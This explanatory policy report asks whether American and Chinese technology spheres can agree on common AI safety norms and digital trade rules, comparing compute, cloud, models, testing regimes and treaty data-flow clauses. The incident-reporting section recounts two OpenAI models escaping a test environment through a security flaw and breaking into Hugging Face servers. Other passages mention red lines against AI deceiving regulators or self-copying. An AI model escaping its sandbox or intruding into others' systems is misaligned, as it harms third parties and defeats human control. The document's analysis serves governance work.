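# Common International Norms for AI Safety and Digital Trade: Can Rival Technology Spheres Agree?

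## What are the rival technology spheres, and what would count as a common norm?

Common international norms for artificial intelligence (AI) and digital trade are standards of conduct that states share. Such norms might settle what a government should require of a company before it releases a powerful model, or whether a government may charge customs duty on software delivered over the internet. Talks on digital trade go back to the late 1990s, while most talks on the safety of advanced AI began in 2023. Both now depend heavily on the governments of the United States and China, the two countries that lead the world in AI, compete over it, and supply much of what other countries use. Each country is at the center of a technology sphere, a group of countries that rely on its chips, AI models, cloud services and technical rules.

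How far the spheres have separated affects what they could agree on. Governments whose companies use the same parts need some common rules to keep trading, and each can hurt the other by cutting off supply. If their companies shared no parts, both governments would have less to lose from disagreement and less to regulate together.

### The layers of dependence

A bank in São Paulo that uses an AI service depends on other countries at several layers. Specialised chips do the calculations, and cloud companies house the chips and rent out computing capacity. Developers use that capacity to train models, and other firms use the models to build applications such as chatbots and coding tools. Technical standards make the parts fit together, and laws determine who may sell or use them.

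The gap between the spheres is widest in chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, even counting the chips that China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million in 2026, while the American firm Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Epoch AI puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

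The gap between the spheres is large, but they are not fully separate. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip in the world, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Other countries also depend on China, which processes about 90% of rare earth minerals, according to *AI's Great Power Paradox*, a 2025 commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Yet a wholly Chinese path from chip to model exists. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia hardware, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026).

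Cloud services are close to being split into two markets, one inside mainland China and one outside it. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 61% of world spending in the third quarter of 2026. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had 4%, and Huawei and Tencent had about 1% each. In mainland China, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent together held 61% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Omdia's *Mainland China's cloud infrastructure market accelerates to 24% growth in Q3 2025* (2026). The two markets are not fully separate because, as Epoch AI points out, American rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power located outside China, subject to checks on who they are and what they do with it.

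American and Chinese models are much closer together, though how close depends on the measure. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in the spring of 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Stanford's index shows a performance gap of only 2.7%, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes as near parity. These findings are compatible, since a model may arrive months late and still score only slightly below the leader. The lag in months is probably more useful for safety policy, because a government can use it to estimate how long a dangerous capability will stay inside one sphere.

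The spheres differ more in how they release models than in how good the models are. American frontier laboratories, which build models at or near the most capable level of the time, mostly keep them proprietary and sell access over the internet. Chinese developers more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, according to the company (Hugging Face, 2026). A European start-up can therefore run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, and so belong to both spheres.

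American companies earn far more at the application layer. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms take in about 10% of the combined AI revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue understates Chinese reach, however, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

Standards are the least divided layer because the United States and China work through the same organisations, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Geopolitical Monitor says each government is trying to write its own preferences into the standards these bodies produce. Some technical reference points already match. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards committee's framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to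 *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. A draft bill in the US Congress would use a similar threshold.

Law is separate because each legislature makes law only for its own territory. A US executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. The EU's AI Act instead puts binding duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

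Observers disagree about whether the AI stack as a whole is one system or two. An analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *China's cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe* saw "a true dual AI stack" emerging. *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch*, a newsletter from the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, judged in July 2026 that the world still had a mostly undivided AI ecosystem with an American and a Chinese stack inside it. The figures above fit the newsletter's description better, except in cloud services, which have already nearly split into two systems.

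### Europe and the mixed buyers

The European Union (EU) has extensive laws but little AI hardware. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%, while Germany and France played marginal roles. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a European share of around 5% for 2031. Europe's one major strength in hardware is the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a European company that wants a frontier model and a cloud large enough to run it at scale will usually buy them from outside Europe.

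The EU's leverage is access to its market, which it can offer or withhold. A foreign developer that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product. This gives the EU influence over how companies behave, but less over whether they serve Europe at all.

Many other states deliberately buy from both powers. Customers in São Paulo, Riyadh and Jakarta can rent computing power from American and Chinese companies. India is warier of Chinese suppliers and has barred TikTok since 2020, but people there can download Chinese open-weight models as easily as people anywhere else.

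Price is one reason. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their competitors for high-end products. CAISI's tests suggest a less uniform advantage. Depending on the task, DeepSeek V4 ran from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison. Geopolitical Monitor argues that the attraction of Chinese infrastructure for many governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America is practical, because it comes with loans and as a complete working system. American suppliers can offer the strongest models and by far the most chips.

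Countries also fear losing a supplier overnight. In June 2026 the US government suspended exports of Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, over worries that people could misuse it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. ICAS observed that American allies had lost access to frontier models without consultation or notice. A country with a second supplier can cope with such a suspension more easily.

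Such buyers complicate talk of two blocs. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications and concluded that the two-sided picture misrepresents where AI capability lies and draws attention away from what third countries are trying to do. Membership of a sphere is better understood as a matter of degree. Saudi Arabia or Brazil can rely mainly on American chips and Chinese models, and its government may want rules that let it keep buying from both countries.

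### Where safety and trade meet

AI safety means preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Governments in different spheres tend to worry about the same few risks. GCSP lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. The last of these is the most contested. The term "AI safety" usually doesn't cover privacy, copyright or job losses.

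Digital trade is trade in goods and services that are ordered or delivered electronically. It includes software, cloud services, data and access to AI models. A shirt ordered from a foreign website counts, as does a subscription to a foreign chatbot, which is also delivered electronically.

Both fields apply to that subscription. The foreign customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June saw it as an imported business service, much like accounting software, while the officials who suspended it saw a possible aid to an attacker. Both descriptions are accurate, and a rule written for one field will affect the other. A government that insists on testing foreign models before sale is taking a safety measure and also setting a condition for market entry. A foreign competitor will want to know whether domestic models face the same test.

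Open-weight models are harder to restrict because, once they are downloaded, the developer cannot suspend access or recall the copies, and customs officers have nothing to inspect. This may be one reason Chinese regulators, too, are reportedly considering limits on overseas access to China's advanced models, including open-weight ones. ICAS says they are motivated by competitiveness as well as security.

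### The ladder of norms

In international affairs, a norm is a shared standard of conduct for states. Similar national laws do not by themselves create one. New York's law on frontier models requires serious incidents to be reported within about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also require rapid reports. GCSP reasonably reads such parallels as a sign of convergence, but New York has no duty to report incidents to Beijing, and either side could repeal its rule without breaking a promise to the other. A norm becomes common across the spheres when states from both commit to one another to follow it, so that each has grounds to complain if another departs from it.

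States can make such commitments in stronger or weaker forms. The times in the table are rough, and political will can shorten or lengthen any of them.

| Rung | Whom it binds | What a breach costs | Usual time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | No one | Nothing in law; confusion in later talks | Months to a few years |
| Political declaration | Governments that sign, in honour only | Embarrassment and lost trust | Weeks to about a year |
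| Technical standard | Firms that adopt it, or whose customers or governments require it | A lost certificate, contract or market | About three years |
| Plurilateral agreement | Only the members that accept it | A formal dispute and possibly retaliation, if the text provides for them | Often five years or more |
| Binding treaty | Every state that ratifies it | A breach of international law, with whatever penalties the treaty contains | Five years to more than twenty |

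Even the most basic common norm, agreement on terms, matters in practice. When Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a line of communication on AI incidents, the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Officials on the two sides could follow the agreement in good faith and still disagree about which incidents it covers.

Countries can agree on political declarations quickly because these require little of them. Britain announced the first AI Safety Summit in June 2023, and by November it had persuaded 28 countries, including China and the United States, to endorse a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI that required no changes to their laws.

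Technical standards start out voluntary but can later gain legal force. The clearest example is the Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards. It was voluntary for governments until 1995, when a new trade agreement made it a benchmark, and import rules that conform to it are now presumed lawful. An AI testing standard could in principle gain legal force the same way, but the existing trade rules that favour international standards apply mainly to goods, and access to an AI model is usually a service.

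A plurilateral agreement is a binding treaty among some members of an organisation. A treaty on the top rung would need wider reach, binding both leading powers and most of the states that buy from them. Treaties can take years or decades. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took about five years from the first American and Soviet drafts in 1965 to its entry into force. An agreement to curb subsidies for overfishing took from 2001 to 2025.

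That second agreement came from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements contain most of the world's trade rules. The WTO has 166 members and decides by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no member present formally objects. Its founding treaty allows votes, but members almost never hold them. A multilateral deal binds all members, while a plurilateral deal binds only those that accept it. Adding a plurilateral deal to the WTO's rulebook still takes a consensus of all members, so a government that doesn't want to join the deal can block its addition. The 66 members behind the Agreement on Electronic Commerce moved in March 2026 to apply it among themselves without waiting for that consensus. A digital trade rule for the entire WTO would need the United States, China, the European Union and India all to refrain from objecting.

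## What would shared AI safety norms have to cover?

Governments and researchers have repeatedly proposed seven shared safety norms. States would make developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and would set limits that no developer may cross. They would tell one another about serious incidents, secure model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) against theft, and keep terrorists and criminals from getting dangerous help from AI. They would also leave decisions about nuclear weapons to humans, and agree on how to treat open-weight models. Nearly all of these norms would require governments to reveal information, some of which a rival could use.

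### What cooperation could give away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival. Joint research could advance the most powerful AI everywhere, including its dangerous uses. It could help the rival more than one's own side. It could expose secrets, such as weak points in a power grid revealed during a study of AI cyberattacks. It could also give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

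The paper then applies these criteria to four kinds of technical work. It finds research on verification (ways to confirm what a developer or government claims about its AI) and protocols (written procedures and best practices) less challenging than work on shared infrastructure and evaluations. It does not rank the areas within each pair.

Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing anything new, although inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and defences. A shared computing cluster can train a dangerous model as easily as it can run a safety experiment. These are reasoned judgements, and the paper does not weigh the benefits of each area, so a low-risk area may also offer little benefit.

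### Testing before release

The most modest norm would require each government to make sure its own developers test frontier models for abilities such as planning a cyberattack or helping to design a pathogen. Governments would reveal only that the tests took place. If they also exchanged results, each would learn how capable the others' unreleased models were.

Exchanging test methods is riskier still. Testers have to draw out a model's full capabilities to find out how much harm it could do, and the same techniques can improve a rival's model. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which significantly improved results on many tasks and which developers have since built into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous skill also helps anyone who wants to build that skill measure their progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this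 risk, but they are also the least connected with catastrophe.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for China and the United States at present. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. This is a serious obstacle to joint testing, but it matters less for an agreed list of what each country should test for. Neither would have to share its models, though each would have to trust the other's word. The Chinese commentators Jia and Wang (2026) recommend in *Governing AI before it governs us* starting with technical safety standards, which they call "the lowest common denominator among states".

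### Limits that no developer may cross

Scientists have gone further than governments in drafting such limits, often called red lines. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. The group's 2023 Ditchley statement called for coordinated global action on AI risks. Its 2024 Beijing statement named specific red lines, including AI systems that deceive regulators or copy themselves without human approval, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recount in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*.

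The statements show that leading experts from both countries can agree on a text about extreme risks. They are weaker evidence that the governments can agree, because the signatories spoke for themselves and had already chosen to attend a dialogue on the subject.

To adopt a red line, a state would have to forbid the conduct in law and be able to detect it. A promise alone reveals almost nothing about the state's models, so it is easy to make and to break. A government that cheated could gain from its rival's restraint, especially where the forbidden conduct is also useful. Self-improvement is the hardest case. The Beijing statement covers systems that improve themselves without human approval, yet the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). American laboratories also use AI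 to speed up AI research. A limit on self-improvement would have to specify how much human involvement is enough, and each side would suspect the other of interpreting it loosely.

### Notice of serious incidents

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits to measure their full hacking ability, but had not given them direct internet access. The models exploited a security flaw to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material for the test, and broke in. This account comes from Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Developers worldwide use Hugging Face, so other governments had good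 reason to want prompt notice.

A norm on incidents would require each state to define an incident, make its companies report incidents, and share the reports internationally. GCSP suggests a definition that includes theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and significant loss of control, and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. The definition would also have to specify whether behaviour during a test counts. The July case is easy to classify as an incident because the models reached another company's systems, but most dangerous behaviour in tests stays inside the laboratory.

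An honest report can hurt the country that makes it, because it may disclose an unreleased model or an unfixed flaw. It also gives critics material, as when Zhong used the OpenAI case to argue that safety gets too little attention under America's market-led approach. Sending a brief notice first and the technical details after the flaw is fixed would reduce the security risk but do little about the embarrassment.

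Failing to share warnings also does harm. Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", 2026) describes cases that year in which a single flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries. Differences between national reporting and disclosure rules delayed the response. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September could carry such warnings if the two sides settle what it should cover.

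### Securing model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying and remove its safeguards. Governments could require developers to meet an agreed level of protection, including limiting who may copy the weights and storing them on secure hardware. The American and Chinese documents that Siddiqui and colleagues studied both treat theft as a problem. A 2023 Tencent report, for instance, described how to stop model information from leaking within a company.

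Each government probably regards the other as the most capable potential thief, and a detailed account of its defences would help an attacker. Bucknall and colleagues therefore propose sharing only high-level standards and developing ways for outsiders to confirm that model weights are protected without seeing them. They point to international cryptographic standards, which countries wrote together while each kept its own systems secret. They also cite the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Those early devices were simple enough to explain without disclosing weapon secrets. An AI safeguard shared in this way would have to be just as easy to separate from the technology it protects.

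A norm against stealing model weights would also leave out distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one and requires no access to the stronger model's weights. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale, although American firms also use the technique (ICAS, 2026). Washington would want the norm to cover distillation. Beijing could reasonably answer that such a clause protects a commercial lead more than safety.

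### Keeping dangerous help from terrorists and criminals

Non-state actors who misuse AI threaten both the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". A Fudan University analysis, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), says this wording shifted the talks from military rivalry to a threat that both sides could acknowledge. Chinese officials have their own reasons for concern. Qing Yuan reports that criminals used AI in 2026 to attack water and power systems in several cities worldwide.

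Governments would have to make companies check high-risk customers, refuse certain requests and watch for repeated attempts to get around the refusals. To catch people who move from one country's models to the other's, they would also have to exchange warnings about suspects. Those warnings could reveal how an intelligence service gathers information, and a government could falsely name a dissident or a rival's contractor as a suspect. Sharing only attack methods, without names, would avoid most of that danger.

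A rival has less to gain from cheating on a norm about engineered pathogens than on most other norms, since such a pathogen would threaten both populations. Cyberattacks are a harder subject because states carry them out too, sometimes through the criminal groups that a norm would target.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state can honour this by not letting AI systems authorise a launch, and it can make the promise without revealing anything. It would also gain little by breaking the promise, since letting a machine decide would expose the state itself to the risk of an accidental war.

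The promise is easy to make partly because it is narrow. It does not stop a military from using AI to interpret radar signals, rank targets or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might then approve whatever the system proposed. Qing Yuan warns that AI command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. A stronger norm could require an independent human check of any AI warning, but no nuclear power is likely to open its command systems so that a rival can confirm the checks take place.

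### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so any testing has to happen before publication. Under a common norm, developers could publish models below an agreed level of danger and would withhold or delay those above it. Publishing a model leaves few secrets to protect, but a state would have to explain why it had withheld one, and others could infer from the explanation what that model can do.

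A limit on open weights would burden some countries more than others. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), names three leading Chinese models released with full weights: Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Beijing might therefore see such a limit as a restriction on Chinese competition, and so might users in poorer countries who rely on models they can run cheaply. However, some American developers also release open weights, including Meta, which released an open-weight version of its strongest model in August 2026.

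GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. Zhou presents this as a Chinese success, but it also points to a real safety problem. The test covers only one skill, which both defenders and attackers can use. But if open models can match closed ones at finding security flaws, a norm that covers only closed models will miss much of the danger. Chinese regulators who are considering their own limits may already have reached a similar conclusion.

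### What American and Chinese documents have in common

To look for common ground between the two countries, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 existing documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, standards, corporate white papers and papers that accompanied new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two authors then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

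| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that are hard to explain or fail in unusual conditions | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
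| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; controls on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

Agreement was strongest on issues that any maker of a complicated product would face, and weaker on dangerous capabilities. Agreement on disclosure was also weak, which is a bad sign for incident notices because they depend on companies and governments telling others what went wrong. The study recommends that governments discuss tests for capabilities relevant to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. It recommends leaving ordinary product safety to standards bodies.

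These ratings call for some caution. The American evidence relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese sample was twice as large and included more corporate papers. The team also did not formally measure how consistently its members sorted the passages. The study does not independently confirm the findings of Bucknall and colleagues, because Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a lead author of both.

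### Domestic rules in late 2026

Governments have since added rules on testing, incidents and which models deserve special attention. They usually identify those models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Jurisdiction | Testing before release | Incident reporting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary, with up to 30 days' government access | Congress is debating rules | Not public; a draft bill would use about 10²⁶ operations |
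| California and New York | Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; about 72 hours in New York | About 10²⁶ operations |
| China | Security assessments for many public AI services; tests for extreme risks in separate frameworks | Frameworks require rapid reports | A special tier near 10²⁶ operations |
| European Union | Binding duty to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models | Binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay | Special duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations |

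The American federal scheme began on 2 June 2026 with a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order provides for classified tests of frontier models' cyber capabilities and bars the government from treating them as a licensing requirement. Officials completed the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American companies could not take part in joint tests even with friendly countries.

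China combines binding rules with guidance. Providers of AI services that could sway public opinion must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration. Tests for the most extreme risks appear in other documents. GCSP describes one of these, a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. A laboratory's framework is a weaker commitment than the EU's legal duty.

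The computation thresholds look easier to reconcile, although the European figure is a tenth of the others, so a model can trigger special duties in the EU but not elsewhere. GCSP favours an international range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with an assessment of the model's capabilities. The assessment is necessary because a distilled model can acquire dangerous skills with far less computation than the model it learned from.

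### How much the *Qiushi* essay shows

In an essay of 16 November 2026, Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, the essay warned, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November under the title *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

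The warning is one sentence in a long essay that gives equal attention to poorer countries' lack of computing power and to export controls. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay recommends starting cooperation on less sensitive topics, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

Other officials have had different priorities. In September China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI dangers that focused first on deepfakes, influence operations and other threats to social stability and did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China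 back.

An essay in *Qiushi* is good evidence that people inside the Chinese system can now discuss loss of control as a serious danger, particularly as Zhong had raised it on the journal's website in July. It is much weaker evidence of whether Beijing would restrain its own developers. The same caution applies to American statements. Washington's executive order treats frontier models as a security concern, but three weeks later Bessent said the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead.

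### Same words, different meanings

Critics can object that agreement on "safety" is worth little if each government means something different by it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official use it extends to political stability. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content than on capabilities relevant to national security. One Chinese test grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as material a model should not produce. American evaluators ask whether a model makes a chemical weapon easier to build than an internet search does. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss the subject and still fail the American one if a skilled user got past the refusal.

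"Control" is ambiguous too. It may mean that an operator can stop a system, that a company can predict what it will do, or that the state can decide what the system tells citizens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definition of control because the term has become so prominent among academics, laboratories and governments. Qing Yuan concedes that countries differ over what security requires and that general agreement often fails to produce compatible rules.

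The United States also attaches political aims to AI. Bessent spoke of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spreading them around the world, which Fudan University interpreted as an attempt to shape global rules. A Chinese negotiator might suspect that an American safety standard would include those values, just as an American might suspect that a Chinese standard would require censorship.

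Governments can avoid much of this trouble by leaving the broad words out of the operative text. A norm could require developers to test whether a model gives a novice working instructions for making a nerve agent, or whether it can copy itself to another server against its operator's orders. Officials in Washington and Beijing could both recognise a failure, even if they disagreed about political speech. Bucknall and colleagues also consider protocols easier to share when they specify outcomes and let each country choose its methods.

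This will work better for some dangers than for others. GCSP lists large-scale manipulation among the undisputed risks, but governments disagree about what manipulation is. A rule against AI systems that sway public opinion could stop a foreign influence campaign, but it could also give a government grounds to suppress criticism of itself. The United States and EU members would have good reason to leave such a rule out of a common norm, even though it covers the danger that China's security minister put first.

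## What would shared digital trade norms have to cover?

Dozens of governments have already accepted binding trade rules on data, software and online services, whereas most proposed safety norms are not backed by a treaty. The United States, the European Union and China have signed different versions of these trade rules, though the wording is often close. The most important difference is who decides whether a government may use an exception.

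### Where the treaties already agree

Some rules cause little argument, such as promises to accept electronic signatures, recognise contracts made online, allow electronic invoices and work towards paperless customs. The USMCA, which joins the United States, Mexico and Canada, and RCEP, which joins China to 14 other Asia-Pacific countries, contain almost the same sentence barring governments from rejecting a signature only because it is electronic. Such rules save companies time and take little control away from governments. By December 2023 negotiators at the WTO had settled 13 topics of this kind, including spam and online consumer protection, according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*.

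### Five disputed rules

A rule on cross-border data flows stops governments from blocking the transfers of information abroad that companies need to do business. It usually allows exceptions for privacy laws and other public policies, within limits that vary by treaty. Companies that serve many countries from a few data centres gain most, and many of the largest are American. European companies also have a large stake, since the EU is the world's biggest exporter and importer of services that can be delivered digitally, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital trade policy* (2024).

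Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country. It differs from a ban on data exports, because a government can let a bank send its records abroad and still require it to keep a copy at home. A rule against localisation stops governments from imposing such requirements, but companies can still choose to store data locally. The rule benefits cloud exporters because they rely on data centres around the world to reduce costs and improve security, as Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation* explains. Localisation helps the owners of local data centres, as well as police and regulators who want the servers within their jurisdiction.

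Customs duties on electronic transmissions would be tariffs on things such as downloaded films and software. The USMCA bans duties on "digital products", which covers computer programs, text, video, images and sound recordings made for commercial sale. The EU's agreement with Singapore bans duties on all "electronic transmissions", which is probably broader. A subscription to an AI model fits more easily under the EU wording, because the customer buys continuing access and may never receive a copy of the program. Exporters and their customers gain from a ban, while governments lose a possible source of revenue and a way to protect local producers.

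An equal treatment rule bars a government from treating a foreign digital product worse than a similar domestic one, for example by charging a fee only on foreign video games. The USMCA version exempts subsidies, so a government may still give money to its own game studios. The EU leaves audio-visual services out of its agreement with Singapore altogether, which protects European support for film and television. RCEP members have not promised equal treatment and only list the treatment of digital products as a subject for discussion. China, which blocks many foreign websites and licenses foreign games, would find a strict version hard to accept.

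Digital services taxes cause the sharpest disputes between the United States and its allies. These taxes usually fall on the revenue that large online companies earn from a country's users, even if the companies have few staff or offices there. Treaties that ban customs duties generally still allow internal taxes, and both the USMCA and RCEP explicitly allow them. But American companies pay much of the tax, and Washington regards many of these taxes as discriminatory. In June 2026 President Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on the exports of countries that impose them, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*.

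### The American model

The USMCA broadly bans restrictions on data transfers. Article 19.11, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), allows a restriction only if it is "necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective". The restriction must also avoid arbitrary discrimination and go no further than the objective requires. A footnote rules out measures that treat transfers differently just because they cross a border, if this puts foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. The article on localisation contains no such exception, so a government that required localisation would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions.

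The CPTPP, a trade agreement among 12 countries including Japan, Canada and Australia, is somewhat looser than the USMCA. The United States helped write the text before President Trump withdrew from the original pact in 2017. The CPTPP includes a sentence, missing from the USMCA, recognising that each country may have its own rules on data transfers. According to the Japan Economic Foundation, it also has a public policy exception for localisation. A government that uses either exception may still have to defend its choice before a panel if another member complains.

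### The European model

The EU's agreement with Singapore prohibits five restrictions, including requirements to store data locally and bans on processing it in the other party's territory. The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2024), the text published before signature, allows governments to depart from these prohibitions for public policy reasons, and a footnote gives "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as one example. The articles on data flows in the USMCA and the CPTPP do not mention AI.

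A separate article gives much stronger protection to privacy law. Each side may adopt the privacy measures it "deems appropriate", including rules on sending personal data abroad, as long as its law provides some general route for transfers. The Japan Economic Foundation traces this approach to model clauses the EU wrote in 2017. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the protection of personal data, and a trade agreement would be an inappropriate place to limit that protection.

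The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore has been in force since 1 February 2026 (European Commission, *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force*, 2026). The EU signed one with South Korea on 10 June, but it still needs the European Parliament's consent (Regfollower, 2026). The EU and Canada concluded negotiations on 30 October but have yet to sign their agreement (European Commission, *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement*, 2026).

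EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that these agreements could commit the EU to potentially unrestricted data flows with ambiguous safeguards. The privacy article in the Singapore text makes that unlikely for personal data, since the EU judges which measures are appropriate. EDRi's concern is stronger for other data, such as factory records, because a government restricting their export would have to meet the narrower public policy test.

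### The Chinese model

RCEP's article on data flows opens with the same sentence as the CPTPP's, recognising each country's own requirements (NUS Centre for International Law, *Selected provisions*, 2023). It also bans restrictions on transfers, but a government may use any measure that "it considers necessary" for a legitimate public policy objective, provided that it avoids arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism. A footnote in *Electronic Commerce*, the version published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), lets the government adopting the measure decide whether it is necessary.

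Security measures have even more protection, because a government may take whatever steps it considers necessary for its essential security interests, and other members may not dispute them. *RCEP's Airtight Data Localization Security Exception* (2021), a post on a trade law blog, notes that this goes further than the usual security exception. Governments also cannot bring a formal case about anything in the chapter. They can only consult one another and refer the matter to a joint committee.

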